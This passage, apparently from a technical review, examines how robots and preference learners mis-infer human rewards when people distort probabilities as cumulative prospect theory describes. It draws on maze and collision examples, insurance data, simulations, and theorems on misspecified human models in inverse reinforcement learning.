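The paper's only test on a separate game is in its appendix. Seventeen people, with a median age of 23, each played two mazes. Players could see the walls and the two possible rewards on each road, but they did not know which set of rewards was in force. The first set applied with 95% probability and the second with 5%. Players had two minutes per maze and had to reach a goal in the fewest possible moves.

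Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each player's route through one maze and used them to predict the same player's route through the other. On average, the CPT model gave the second route a significantly higher probability than the other model did (p < 0.05), a result that flexibility alone cannot produce.

Two of the choices show why the noisy-rational model did worse. In both, most players picked the option with the lower average score. In the first, 12 of the 17 players gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which averages 1.25. In the second, 15 of the 17 took the safer road, which paid 0.9 points with a 5% chance of 0.1 more, for an average of 0.905. The other road paid 1.6 points but carried a 5% chance of a result 10 points lower, for an average of 1.1.

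At least ten players must have made both choices, so they were reckless about an unlikely gain and cautious about an unlikely loss. A utility function that only flattens as rewards rise cannot explain the first choice, and one that only steepens cannot explain the second. A utility function could fit both if it steepened over gains and dropped sharply for losses.

The textbook CPT parameters, which fail on the cup task, predict both of these choices without fitting. Taken on their own, the 5% chance of 25 scores 2.2 against 1.8 for the certain 2 points, and the safer road scores 0.9 against −0.4 for the one with the possible loss. Players were told the odds in the maze but had to learn them by watching or trying in the cup task. The difference in results is consistent with people overweighting small chances mainly when those chances are stated. However, the two games also differ in probabilities,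 stakes and time limits, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The researchers set the two-minute limit partly so that players could not compute the best route and had to rely on rough calculations. Some players may therefore have followed a shortcut, such as heading for the largest number on the map. If so, CPT would have predicted their route without describing how they chose it.

Later research has so far added little direct evidence from people working with robots. In a pilot study, *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people reached for targets while a robot physically helped or disturbed them with a probability between 10% and 90%. Their responses to those probabilities differed greatly from person to person. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared CPT with expected utility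 for learning rewards in robot navigation, using preferences generated by risk-sensitive users in preliminary experiments.

### How much depends on a near tie

Choosing the stable tower is a mistake by the standard of expected reward, because it gives up one expected point out of 21. Kwon and colleagues concluded that people are most likely to make such choices when the expected rewards are close. In the driving survey, they checked this by asking about cases where one action was much better than the other, and people chose the better action 93% of the time.

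This limits how often the noisy-rational model should fail. If most of a robot's partners have one clearly better option, the model will usually predict their actions correctly. But a majority can make the risk-averse or risk-seeking choice even when the options' average rewards are not close. The maze players who went for the 25 points gave up more than a third of the average reward, and those who took the safer road gave up almost a fifth. In the first Allais choice, people who take the certain $1 million turn down a gamble worth $1.39 million on average.

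A near tie should also make a noisy-rational robot unsure what the person will choose. If θ is set so that 93% of people choose an option with a 10-point advantage, the unstable tower's one-point advantage gives it a probability of only 56%. A robot using this estimate would treat the two towers as almost equally likely and might wait to see which cup the person reached for. Later planners that adapt to an unknown partner use this kind of observation.

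However, the size of a person's mistake is a poor guide to how much it disrupts a robot that failed to predict it. Someone who builds the stable tower loses only one point on average, but a robot that has already reached for the wrong cup must put it back and start again, no matter how close the two towers were in value.

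## What goes wrong when a reward is inferred from risky choices

A robot that wrongly predicts which tower a person will build can correct itself once the person picks up a cup. An error in an inferred reward lasts longer, because the robot carries the reward into new tasks. Risky choices produce such errors when a person distorts probabilities and the learning algorithm assumes that they don't. Either the distorted probabilities or the reward could explain the person's caution, but the algorithm keeps the probabilities at their true values and so attributes all of the caution to the reward.

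### How a collision comes to look four times as bad

Suppose a robot watches someone choose between a quick route through a crowd, with a 1% chance of a collision, and a slower route with no chance of one. To this person, a collision is as bad as 100 seconds of delay, and each extra second is as bad as the last. But they weight the chance of a loss as CPT describes, with the median parameter from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment. A 1% chance then has a decision weight of about 0.040, so the person will accept up to 4 seconds of delay to avoid it.

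A learner that assumes expected utility solves 0.01 × C = 4 seconds and infers a penalty C of 400 seconds, four times the true penalty.

If the robot then applies this penalty to a 50% chance of collision, it will predict that the person will accept a delay of up to 0.5 × 400 = 200 seconds. The person's weight for a 50% chance is about 0.45, so they will accept only 45 seconds, and the robot overstates their caution by a factor of 4.4.

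The table repeats the calculation for other risks. The true penalty is 100 seconds in every row.

| Chance of collision | Decision weight | Longest delay accepted | Penalty the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.040 | 4.0 seconds | 397 seconds |
| 5% | 0.111 | 11.1 seconds | 223 seconds |
| 10% | 0.170 | 17.0 seconds | 170 seconds |
| 50% | 0.454 | 45.4 seconds | 91 seconds |
| 90% | 0.775 | 77.5 seconds | 86 seconds |

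A robot that learned only from 50% risks would make the opposite mistake. It would infer a penalty of 91 seconds, so it would expect the person to accept less than one second of delay to avoid a 1% risk, when they would accept four seconds.

A penalty of 397 seconds predicts the choices about 1% risks as well as the true model does, so those choices can't reveal the error. The mismatch appears only when the probabilities vary. Even then, a learner with a single penalty will fit a compromise value that depends on the mix of risks in its data.

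A learner that could also fit a curved utility function for delay would match every row of the table, but it would mispredict choices about a different kind of collision. If a bump were half as bad, the learner would predict that the person accepts 32 seconds of delay to avoid a 50% chance of it, when they would actually accept 23.

### A simulated robot in a crowd

In a preliminary study from July 2026, Tung and colleagues used simulations to measure how much this error worsens the performance of a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot could take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene and recorded five features of the result, including the robot's progress, its distance from pedestrians and the number of collisions. A simulated user then compared pairs of actions.

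One user maximised expected utility. The other two followed CPT, the first with the 1992 parameters and the second with stronger loss aversion and probability weighting. Under Prelec's weighting function, which Tung and colleagues used, a 1% chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.057 for the first CPT user and 0.117 for the second. Both CPT users would therefore mislead a learner even more than the person in the collision example.

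The researchers trained two learners on the comparisons. One assumed expected utility with linear values and estimated only the reward weights, while the other also estimated the CPT parameters. In new scenes, they measured each learner's regret, which is how much worse its chosen action was than the one the user would have chosen. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

For both CPT users, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. For the expected-utility user, the expected-utility learner had lower regret. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the CPT learner's extra parameters, which were unnecessary here and could make learning less efficient.

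All the users were simulated, and the CPT users chose by the same formula the CPT learner was fitting. This is the best case for the CPT learner, since real people follow the formula only approximately. The CPT users also had curved value functions and loss aversion, so the results do not show how much of the gap came from probability weighting.

The simulated user's distorted values determined the regret, so a robot scored well if it gave rare collisions the same exaggerated weight as the user did. If that weighting is a mistake, a better test would score the robot's actions by their undistorted expected reward, which might change how the two learners compare.

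### The same error in insurance and health choices

Real insurance choices show a similar pattern. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 American households that had chosen deductibles (the part of a claim the household pays itself) for car and home insurance. The researchers estimated each household's chance of making a claim and then fitted models of its choices.

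The estimated coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how sharply the utility curve bends, was 0.0129 when the model assumed that households used the true probabilities. It fell to 0.00064, about a twentieth of that, when the model allowed for distorted probabilities. The households chose as if a 2% chance of a claim were about 8% and a 10% chance about 16%.

Someone with the higher coefficient at every level of wealth would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $54 or winning any sum, however large. Rabin described absurd consequences of this kind.

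It also carries over badly from one risk to another. The table shows how much each fitted model implies a household would pay to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500.

| Chance of a claim | Average saving | True probabilities assumed | Distortion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | $34 | $57 |
| 5% | $25 | $75 | $75 |
| 12.5% | $62.50 | $154 | $114 |

The models give the same figure at 5%, but the expected-utility model gives a lower figure for the smaller risk and a higher one for the larger risk. A robot that fitted a penalty to moderate risks would make the same two errors. Barseghyan and colleagues note that their data cannot separate probability weighting from mistaken beliefs about the chance of a claim. The difference matters to a robot because telling someone the true odds could correct a mistaken belief.

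The researchers could separate curved utility from distorted probabilities because households chose from more than two deductibles. In their example, a household with a 5% chance of a claim would pay $50 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It could either have linear utility and treat the 5% as 10%, or have curved utility and use the true probability. It would pay another $25 to lower the deductible to $250 in the first case, but only $18.61 in the second. A robot could make the same distinction by observing choices about losses of several sizes at the same probability.

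Nobody can observe a household's true utility to check such estimates. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) had a partial substitute because they measured the same preferences in two ways. They asked students to imagine living their last 20 years in poor health. In one task, the students could gamble on a treatment that would either restore full health or kill them immediately. In the other, which involved no risk, they could give up some years of life for full health.

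Under the usual assumptions, both tasks should give a health state the same value, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). But for the mildest condition, the gamble gave 0.75 and the other task 0.665. When the researchers corrected for each student's measured loss aversion, probability weighting and utility for years of life, the values fell to 0.506 and 0.492, which were not significantly different. An expected-utility learner would therefore have underestimated how much the students minded poor health, because it would have treated their reluctance to risk death as evidence that they minded it less.

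The correction depends on an assumption about the students' reference point, and the corrected values are far below the 0.876 in the standard Dutch valuation. The two tasks agreed only when Lipman and colleagues used curves measured separately for each student. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula and a power function for utility, the tasks still differed by about 0.1. A robot that uses a standard CPT formula may likewise remove only part of the error.

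### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Robots often learn from long sequences of actions, where a person can depart from the best plan in many ways besides distorting probabilities. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared eight kinds of departure. They used simulated people because a real person's reward function is unknown, so they couldn't have checked whether a robot had inferred it correctly.

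They described each bias as a change to the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning in a Markov decision process:

V(s) = max over actions a of [sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + d·V(s′))]

V(s) is the highest total reward a person can expect from state s. P is the probability of reaching each next state, r is the immediate reward and d is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A rational person computes V and takes the action that achieves the maximum, while a biased person does the same with one part of the equation altered.

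| Part altered | Bias | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | Boltzmann rationality | better actions are only more likely |
| probabilities | illusion of control | random events seem more or less predictable than they are |
| probabilities | optimism or pessimism | good or bad outcomes seem more likely |
| reward | prospect bias | large rewards shrink, and losses count for more or less |
| sum of present and future reward | extremal | only the best moment counts |
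| discount or planning horizon | three forms of short-sightedness | near rewards count for too much |

The main tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible levels each, giving 64 possible reward functions. The problems were small enough for the researchers to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so any error came from the behaviour or the model of the person, not from approximation.

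Each learner's score is its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner that starts with all 64 possible reward functions equally likely and learns nothing scores 4.16. One that finally gives the true function a probability of 1% scores 4.61, which is worse.

### Worse than learning nothing

When Chan and colleagues used the noisy-rational model to infer rewards from biased people, it did far worse than the correct model. In some cases it did worse than the prior, the probabilities the robot started with. Using the wrong model also harmed the inference much more than differences between the biases did.

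The collision example shows how learning from a person's choices can leave a robot worse off than ignoring them. Suppose the robot initially considers penalties of 100 and 400 seconds equally likely, and the safe route takes 3 seconds longer. With θ = 1, the noisy-rational formula gives the safe route a probability of 12% if the penalty is 100 and 73% if it is 400. The true penalty is 100, but the person overweights the 1% risk and takes the safe route about 72% of the time. After seven safe choices out of ten, the robot's odds against the true penalty rise from even to more than 9,000 to 1.

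Chan and colleagues fixed the noisy-rational learner's θ at 10, which made the learner overconfident and caused part of the harm. Fitting a lower θ to the data could limit that harm, but it would not identify which bias caused the robot's errors.

The researchers also gave the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a small nearby reward because they do not plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, distant one. A noisy-rational learner infers that the distant reward cannot be much better.

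A learner may not need a perfect model of the person's bias. In many of the tests, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the noisy-rational learner. The same was true of a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

Chan and colleagues also compared biased and rational people when the robot had the correct model of each. When the robot had 30 steps of behaviour to learn from, every bias except prospect bias revealed more about a person's rewards than rational behaviour did, for at least one strength of the bias. Optimism revealed the most, followed by the illusion of control and Boltzmann noise. Chan and colleagues had expected rational behaviour to reveal the most.

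A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. Suppose one action earns a whole number of points, at least 1, that the robot doesn't know, and the other earns nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so their choices do not reveal the number. A noisy-rational person with θ = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 point, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. A robot could in principle learn the number from how often this person takes the other action, but it would need tens of thousands of choices to distinguish 9 points from 10, because the person would almost always take the first action in either case.

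Optimism can also make a person's reward easier to infer. In a simulated grid of slippery ice, a rational person near a hole moved away from it whichever of two rewards was larger. An overoptimistic person risked falling in and headed for the larger reward, which revealed which one it was.

The researchers found a similar result with simulated drivers merging between two cars. The robot had to infer which of four weights a driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in almost the same way under all four weights, and the robot's log loss was 1.383, close to the 1.386 expected from guessing among four equally likely options. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake when they placed enough weight on speed. For these drivers, the robot's log loss was only 0.690.

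These results show the best case for each bias rather than its typical effect, because the comparison used the strength of each bias that helped inference most. Many other strengths made inference harder, and the robot needed the correct model to benefit.

Probability weighting can help or hinder inference in the same way. Suppose the collision penalty is either 100 or 200 seconds and the safe route takes 5 seconds longer. A person who uses the true 1% probability of a collision takes the quick route in both cases, because the expected penalty is only 1 or 2 seconds. For a person who gives that probability a decision weight of 0.040, the weighted penalty is about 4 or 8 seconds, so they take the quick route if the penalty is 100 and the safe one if it is 200. A robot that knows the weight can infer the penalty from a single choice. But if the safe route takes only 1.5 seconds longer, this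 person takes it in both cases, and only the choice of the person who uses the true probability reveals the penalty.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found a related advantage in risky choices. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, so not quarantining them reveals nothing about how a person weighs freedom against public health. The decision reveals more when the traveller has symptoms and no test result. Laidlaw and Russell proved that a learner can identify the trade-off from the probability at which the person switches from one decision to the other, and that it needs fewer decisions when more cases lie near that point.

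Their result also covers some people who decide imperfectly, such as those who ignore part of the evidence, but it does not correct for distorted probabilities. Someone who overweights a small chance of disease would order a quarantine at a lower probability than they otherwise would, and the learner would overestimate how much they cared about missing a case.

### Why prospect bias was the exception

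The prospect bias in Chan and colleagues' study replaces a positive reward r with log(1 + r) and a negative one with −c·log(1 + |r|), where c sets how much losses count. Unlike CPT, it leaves probabilities at their true values. The simulated person therefore maximises expected utility, with a curved utility for each reward, and cannot produce the common-ratio effect or the Allais paradox.

The compression of rewards may explain why this bias never helped. Rewards of 3 and 4 become about 1.39 and 1.61, so a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.22. If different rewards look more alike to the person, their behaviour is likely to vary less from one reward to another. We therefore can't infer much about the effects of probability weighting from the noisy-rational model's failures with this bias, or from how little the biased behaviour reveals about the reward.

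The illusion of control comes closer. It raises each probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two outcomes and n = 0.69, it turns a 1% chance into about 4.0%, almost exactly the weight in the collision example. But the most informative setting was n = 0.1, which turns 1% into 39%, so the finding that it helps is only indirect evidence about the milder distortions in the 1992 experiment.

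### Learning, avoiding or changing the bias

A robot can benefit from a bias only if it can find out what the bias is. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) had already reported an attempt to learn biases from data. Learning them helped somewhat, but the neural network used to imitate human planning introduced errors that far outweighed the benefit. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. Chan and colleagues gave the robot the exact model of the human, so their results show how much a robot can gain from knowing a bias, but not how it could learn the bias.

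*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied people who learn by trial and error which of several options pays best, but sometimes misperceive a success or a failure. If they misperceive at a fixed rate, they act exactly like unbiased people whose options have different success rates. An observer who sees only the actions and does not know the true success rates cannot tell the two apart, however many actions they see.

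People with confirmation bias discount results that contradict what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer can detect this bias by making one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person abandons the option, while a sufficiently confident biased person keeps choosing it. The same test can fail to detect a fixed misperception. A robot that can measure the real risk of collision is in a better position than this observer, because it can rule out a higher risk as the explanation for a person's caution.

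*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how much expected reward each person gives up, instead of modelling the bias. In the collision example, suppose the robot knows that the person never gives up more than 3 seconds' worth. If they accept a 4-second delay to avoid a 1% risk, the penalty must be at least 100 seconds, because 4 − 0.01 × 100 = 3. That range includes the true penalty, which a learner that assumed perfect choices would have ruled out. But the estimate is less precise, because if the person refuses a 5-second delay, the same limit allows any penalty up to 800 seconds.

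Observing more people can narrow the range of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) showed that imperfect demonstrators can narrow it greatly when the robot also observes an optimal demonstrator. Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, imperfect demonstrators are enough on their own. They also constructed cases in which noisy-rational learners kept a fixed error, while the new method's error could be made as small as desired. However, a limit set too low can exclude the true reward.

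Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead lowered θ for comparisons that a language model rated as likely to be biased, which gave those comparisons less weight. The models they trained were less likely to prefer biased answers. Lowering θ protects a learner from misleading evidence, but it also discards what a correct model could have learned from the bias. When a bias leads someone to choose the worse option, lowering θ weakens that evidence but cannot turn it into evidence for the better option.

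Designers can also try to change how people choose. Chan and colleagues suggested training people to act short-sightedly when a robot is learning from them, since this could reveal more about their rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with real people, but trained them to compare robot behaviours in the way the learning algorithm assumed, using two different models of how people compare them. The training worked in the original task, but when people had to apply it in a new one, they no longer followed one of the two models, possibly because the process was too tiring. The study did not address risk aversion, so it remains untested whether such training would stop people from overweighting a 1% chance of a collision.

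## How much error in the human model reward inference can tolerate

No robot will have a perfect model of the people it learns from. In the collision example, ignoring probability weighting made a penalty look four times as large as it was, but that model was far from how the person chose. A designer whose model is nearly right needs to know whether the inferred reward will be nearly right too. Two groups of researchers have studied this mathematically, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

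### A person who misleads the learner

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) considers a learner that picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. It measures the human model's error by the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. It also assumes that a learner with the correct human model would recover the true reward exactly, which excludes sampling error.

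Their first theorem shows that a slightly wrong human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. It covers any task with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any set of recorded actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and under every reward, yet whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This is true even when the recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take.

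In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter sets whether low or high numbers give more reward. The learner sees one choice, at the top of the range, and infers that high numbers give more reward. Low numbers actually give more, but the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is a trillionth wide, fewer than one choice in a thousand falls inside it, so the person otherwise behaves almost exactly as the model predicts.

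Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that happened to be recorded. The same person would almost never produce that record again, and a large new sample of their actions would lead to the right reward.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

The second theorem rules out such quirks by assuming strong log-concavity, a condition on how the probability of an action changes with the reward. Suppose a person who walks around a rug loses 1 point for the extra distance and gains w points for sparing the rug. A robot is given the first number and has to infer w. With θ = 1, the noisy-rational model gives the detour a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−(w − 1))). Raising w from 0 to 1 adds 0.62 to the logarithm of this probability, raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.38, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 0.19.

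The curve therefore bends downwards, which is what log-concavity means. It is strongly log-concave if the bend is always at least some positive amount c. Here the bend equals the probability of the detour times the probability of the straight path, so it is at least 0.105 for w between 0 and 3.

Under this condition, Hong and colleagues proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

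where the average covers only the states the person visits, under their true reward. In the rug example 2/c is about 19, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a squared error of up to 0.19, or an error of about 0.44 points. If w could be as high as 10, the person would almost always take the detour, c would shrink to about 0.0001, and 2/c would exceed 16,000. The guarantee is weakest when a person's behaviour is so predictable that it reveals little about their reward.

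With unlimited data, no model can predict the person better than their true choice frequencies do, so the true reward fits worse than the best-fitting one by at most the KL divergence. If the true reward is at distance d from the best-fitting one, strong log-concavity means it must fit worse by at least (c/2)·d², so (c/2)·d² cannot exceed the divergence. This proof requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, while Hong and colleagues' proof also requires it of the person's behaviour.

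The condition can fail even for sensible behaviour. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is worth the larger of w and 10 − w, and it is the best move only when w is below 4 or above 6. Someone who goes up could therefore have a low w or a high one, and a slight error in the human model could switch the learner's estimate from one to the other.

### Tests with simulated and real people

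Hong and colleagues then measured both kinds of error in simulations. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal worth 3 points, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1 point. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move, and others cared too little about later rewards.

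As the researchers strengthened each bias, the reward error grew at most linearly with the KL divergence. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did, because the same bias changed behaviour more in some grids than in others.

The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from players who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

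To test this on real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's model of the players began as near-optimal, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitated human behaviour. The reward error fell as the model improved.

These results are encouraging, but in every test the learner had to infer only a single number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a pad. A learner has far fewer ways to go wrong with one unknown number than with a whole reward function. In the human test, the model also improved along a single path that led straight to the right answer, which a designer's successive models may not follow.

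### Which departures the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) allows the reward to be any function of the state, the action and the result. It considers a learner with unlimited data, which finds a reward that perfectly explains the person's behaviour under its assumed model of them. It then analyses when that reward has the same best policies as the true one, and when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

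| Assumed model | Best policies are right if | Full ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the person is exactly optimal | never guaranteed |
| Noisy-rational | the person's most likely action is always the best one | at most θ is wrong |
| Reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour | no simple rule | at most the size of the bonus is wrong |

A wrong θ does no harm here because it only rescales the inferred reward. Under the condition in the middle row, people can make mistakes with any frequency and in any pattern, as long as the best action remains the most common. But this has to hold for every reward the person might have.

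### Large errors from slight misspecification

The 2023 results classify a reward as right or wrong, so they don't show how serious an error is. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure error as a distance between reward functions. The distance ignores differences that never affect the ranking of policies and rescales the rest to a standard size. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate found that very mild misspecification of the human model can produce very large errors by this measure.

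Skalse and Abate proved that in every model where behaviour varies smoothly with reward, a small change in the person's behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking of their options. For example, the noisy-rational model gives the detour around the rug a probability of 50.5% if it is better by 0.02 points and 49.5% if it is worse by 0.02 points, so a shift of one percentage point reverses the ranking.

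Their later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges that the basic proof relies on rewards close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have. But requiring larger rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a person who gets 10.02 points for the detour and 10 for the straight path is just as close to indifferent.

Two other theorems show that a learner with a slightly wrong discount on later rewards, or slightly wrong probabilities of outcomes, cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards. For the discount, suppose a reward function adds 900 points now and subtracts 1,000 at the next step. A person who values the next step at 0.90 of the present is unaffected, because the two amounts cancel. At 0.91 they leave a loss of 10 points, and scaling up both amounts would increase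 the loss.

The theorem about probabilities matters more for risky choices. Suppose a person treats a 1% chance of collision on the quick route as 4%, and loses 100 points in a collision and nothing in a safe arrival. They then value the quick route at −4 points. They would value it the same if they gained 140 points from a collision and lost 10 from a safe arrival, because 0.04 × 140 − 0.96 × 10 is also −4. At the true 1%, the quick route is worth −1 under the first reward and −8.5 under the second. If the safe route is worth −3, a robot using the true probability would take the quick route under the first reward and the safe route under the second.

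### Why the two conclusions differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how each group measures the reward error. If the detour is truly better by 0.02 points and the learner infers it is worse by 0.02, the squared error is 0.0016, which Hong and colleagues would count as nearly perfect, but Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the worst possible. The more useful measure depends on what the robot does next. If it only has to choose between these two paths, it loses 0.02 points. If it moves to a job where plans differ only in how many rugs they cross, it will choose the worst plan.

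Hong and colleagues acknowledge that new environments can magnify a small error in the reward, which is why their theorem bounds the error in the reward's parameters and not the loss in the robot's performance. Skalse and Abate's distance limits the loss in performance, but only in the environment for which they calculate it. Their 2023 paper shows that none of the standard models can guarantee a reward that works under any other set of probabilities, even when the model of the person is correct.

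The groups also seek different guarantees. Hong and colleagues' second theorem concerns the average error for one person with one true reward, and it assumes that only one reward fits the data best. For Skalse and Abate, the guarantee fails if the learner could confuse even one pair of rewards, however strange. If the person treated the 1% risk as 1.1% instead of 4%, the misleading reward would have to give nearly 1,900 points for a collision before it changed the robot's choice.

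A designer can exclude such rewards by assuming that nobody enjoys collisions. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true reward. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's goals from their biases.

### A person who follows CPT

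Neither group tested a person who follows CPT. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists prospect theory as a topic for later work. The crowd-navigation simulations by Tung and colleagues included CPT users, but at only two strengths of distortion, too few to show how reward error grows with distortion. Readers can still check the theorems' conditions by hand.

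Skalse and Abate's condition for the noisy-rational model is that a person's most likely action is the one with the highest expected reward. This condition fails in the cup-stacking task, where 84% of people chose the tower with the lower expected reward. Weaker probability weighting would cause fewer such reversals but would not eliminate them, because some rewards always make two options almost equally good, and even a slight distortion can then change which one people choose.

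Hong and colleagues' condition can hold in the collision example, where a noisy-rational learner that infers only the penalty is strongly log-concave if the penalty has an upper limit, say 500 seconds. Suppose the safe route takes 3 seconds longer, θ is 1 and the true penalty is 100 seconds. The table compares the resulting error with the largest error the theorem allows.

| How the person weights the 1% risk | Inferred penalty | Actual error | Largest error allowed |
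|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 110 seconds | 10 seconds | about 16 seconds |
| 4.0% (median CPT parameter) | 397 seconds | 297 seconds | about 660 seconds |

The theorem gives a useful limit for the mild distortion, but for the distortion that Tversky and Kahneman measured, it allows an error larger than the whole range of penalties. The reward error is proportional to the distortion in both rows, so a robot that already knows which kind of reward to look for benefits from a better model. But a gap of three percentage points in the weight of a 1% risk is not a small error, because the inferred penalty depends on the ratio of the weight to the actual probability.

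Hong and colleagues also give a bound for people with false beliefs about probabilities, but it is too loose to help here. Their gridworlds have five actions, rewards of up to 4 points and a discount of 0.98. With an error of 0.01 in the believed probabilities, the bound would allow a KL divergence of up to 1,000, while the divergence in the second row of the table is about 1.

Switching the learner to CPT does not secure the guarantee either, because the CPT parameters will also be slightly wrong. Strong log-concavity requires each extra second of penalty to lower the log-probability of the quick route by more than the one before. But CPT's value curve flattens as losses grow, so once the penalty is so large that the person rarely takes that route, each extra second lowers its log-probability by less.

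### Why more data does not remove the bias

Random mistakes push the reward estimate in both directions, so they tend to cancel as the robot sees more choices. Probability weighting, however, pushes every estimate from a 1% risk in the same direction, so the error does not cancel. More data only helps the robot locate more precisely the reward that brings its model closest to the person's behaviour, and that reward may differ from the person's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise distinguishes the reward that a model implies, which remains well defined when the model is wrong, from the person's own reward.

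In the second row of the table, the estimate after 100 choices would be about 397 seconds, with a standard error of 22. After 10,000 choices, the standard error would be about 2 and the true penalty of 100 seconds would lie more than 130 standard errors away, so the robot would be almost certain of the wrong answer. Adding more people would not help if most of them overweight small risks, because their errors would not cancel.

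A simulation in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the difference between noise and misspecification. An algorithm had to identify an agent's attitude to risk from a list of candidates. Even when the agent made the best choice only 60% of the time, the algorithm could tentatively identify the right candidate after about 100 rounds. But when the true attitude was missing from the list, the algorithm chose a neighbouring one. It inferred that the agent judged options by the average of their worst 10% of outcomes, when the agent actually used the worst 5%. That error is modest because the list happened to include a close match.

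Observing a person in different conditions can reveal more about their reward than observing the same choice again. If a reward that favours collisions fits a person's behaviour when the risk of collision is 1%, watching them avoid a crowd when the risk is 50% would rule it out, because someone who gained from collisions would head into the crowd. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses which conditions to observe, for instance by changing the friction or weight of the objects a robot handles. The method learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

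Villin and colleagues' main guarantee assumes that the demonstrator follows a form of the noisy-rational model with a known level of noise. For other demonstrators, they add an error proportional to how far the person falls short of that model's best behaviour. More demonstrations do not reduce this part of the error, because a person who overweights small risks will usually keep doing so.

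## Learning a person's rewards and risk attitude together

A robot that mistakes probability weighting for a strong dislike of collisions could, in principle, correct the error by estimating the person's weighting and reward from the same behaviour. Several methods attempt all or part of this, but none can work from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it, however much behaviour it observes, unless it assumes something about one or the other.

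### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In a poker example from the paper, Alice has a strong hand that loses to only one pair of cards Bob could hold, but Bob has been playing as if he holds it. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds are against Bob holding those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he has played so confidently. Exactly opposite goals can explain the same call when they are paired with different ways of judging who is likely to win.

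Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. Suppose someone always walks around crowds. These explanations fit equally well:

- they dislike collisions and plan sensibly;
- they want collisions and always pick the worst way to get what they want;
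- they want nothing and walk around crowds out of habit;
- they get a reward for each action they happen to take, whatever its result.

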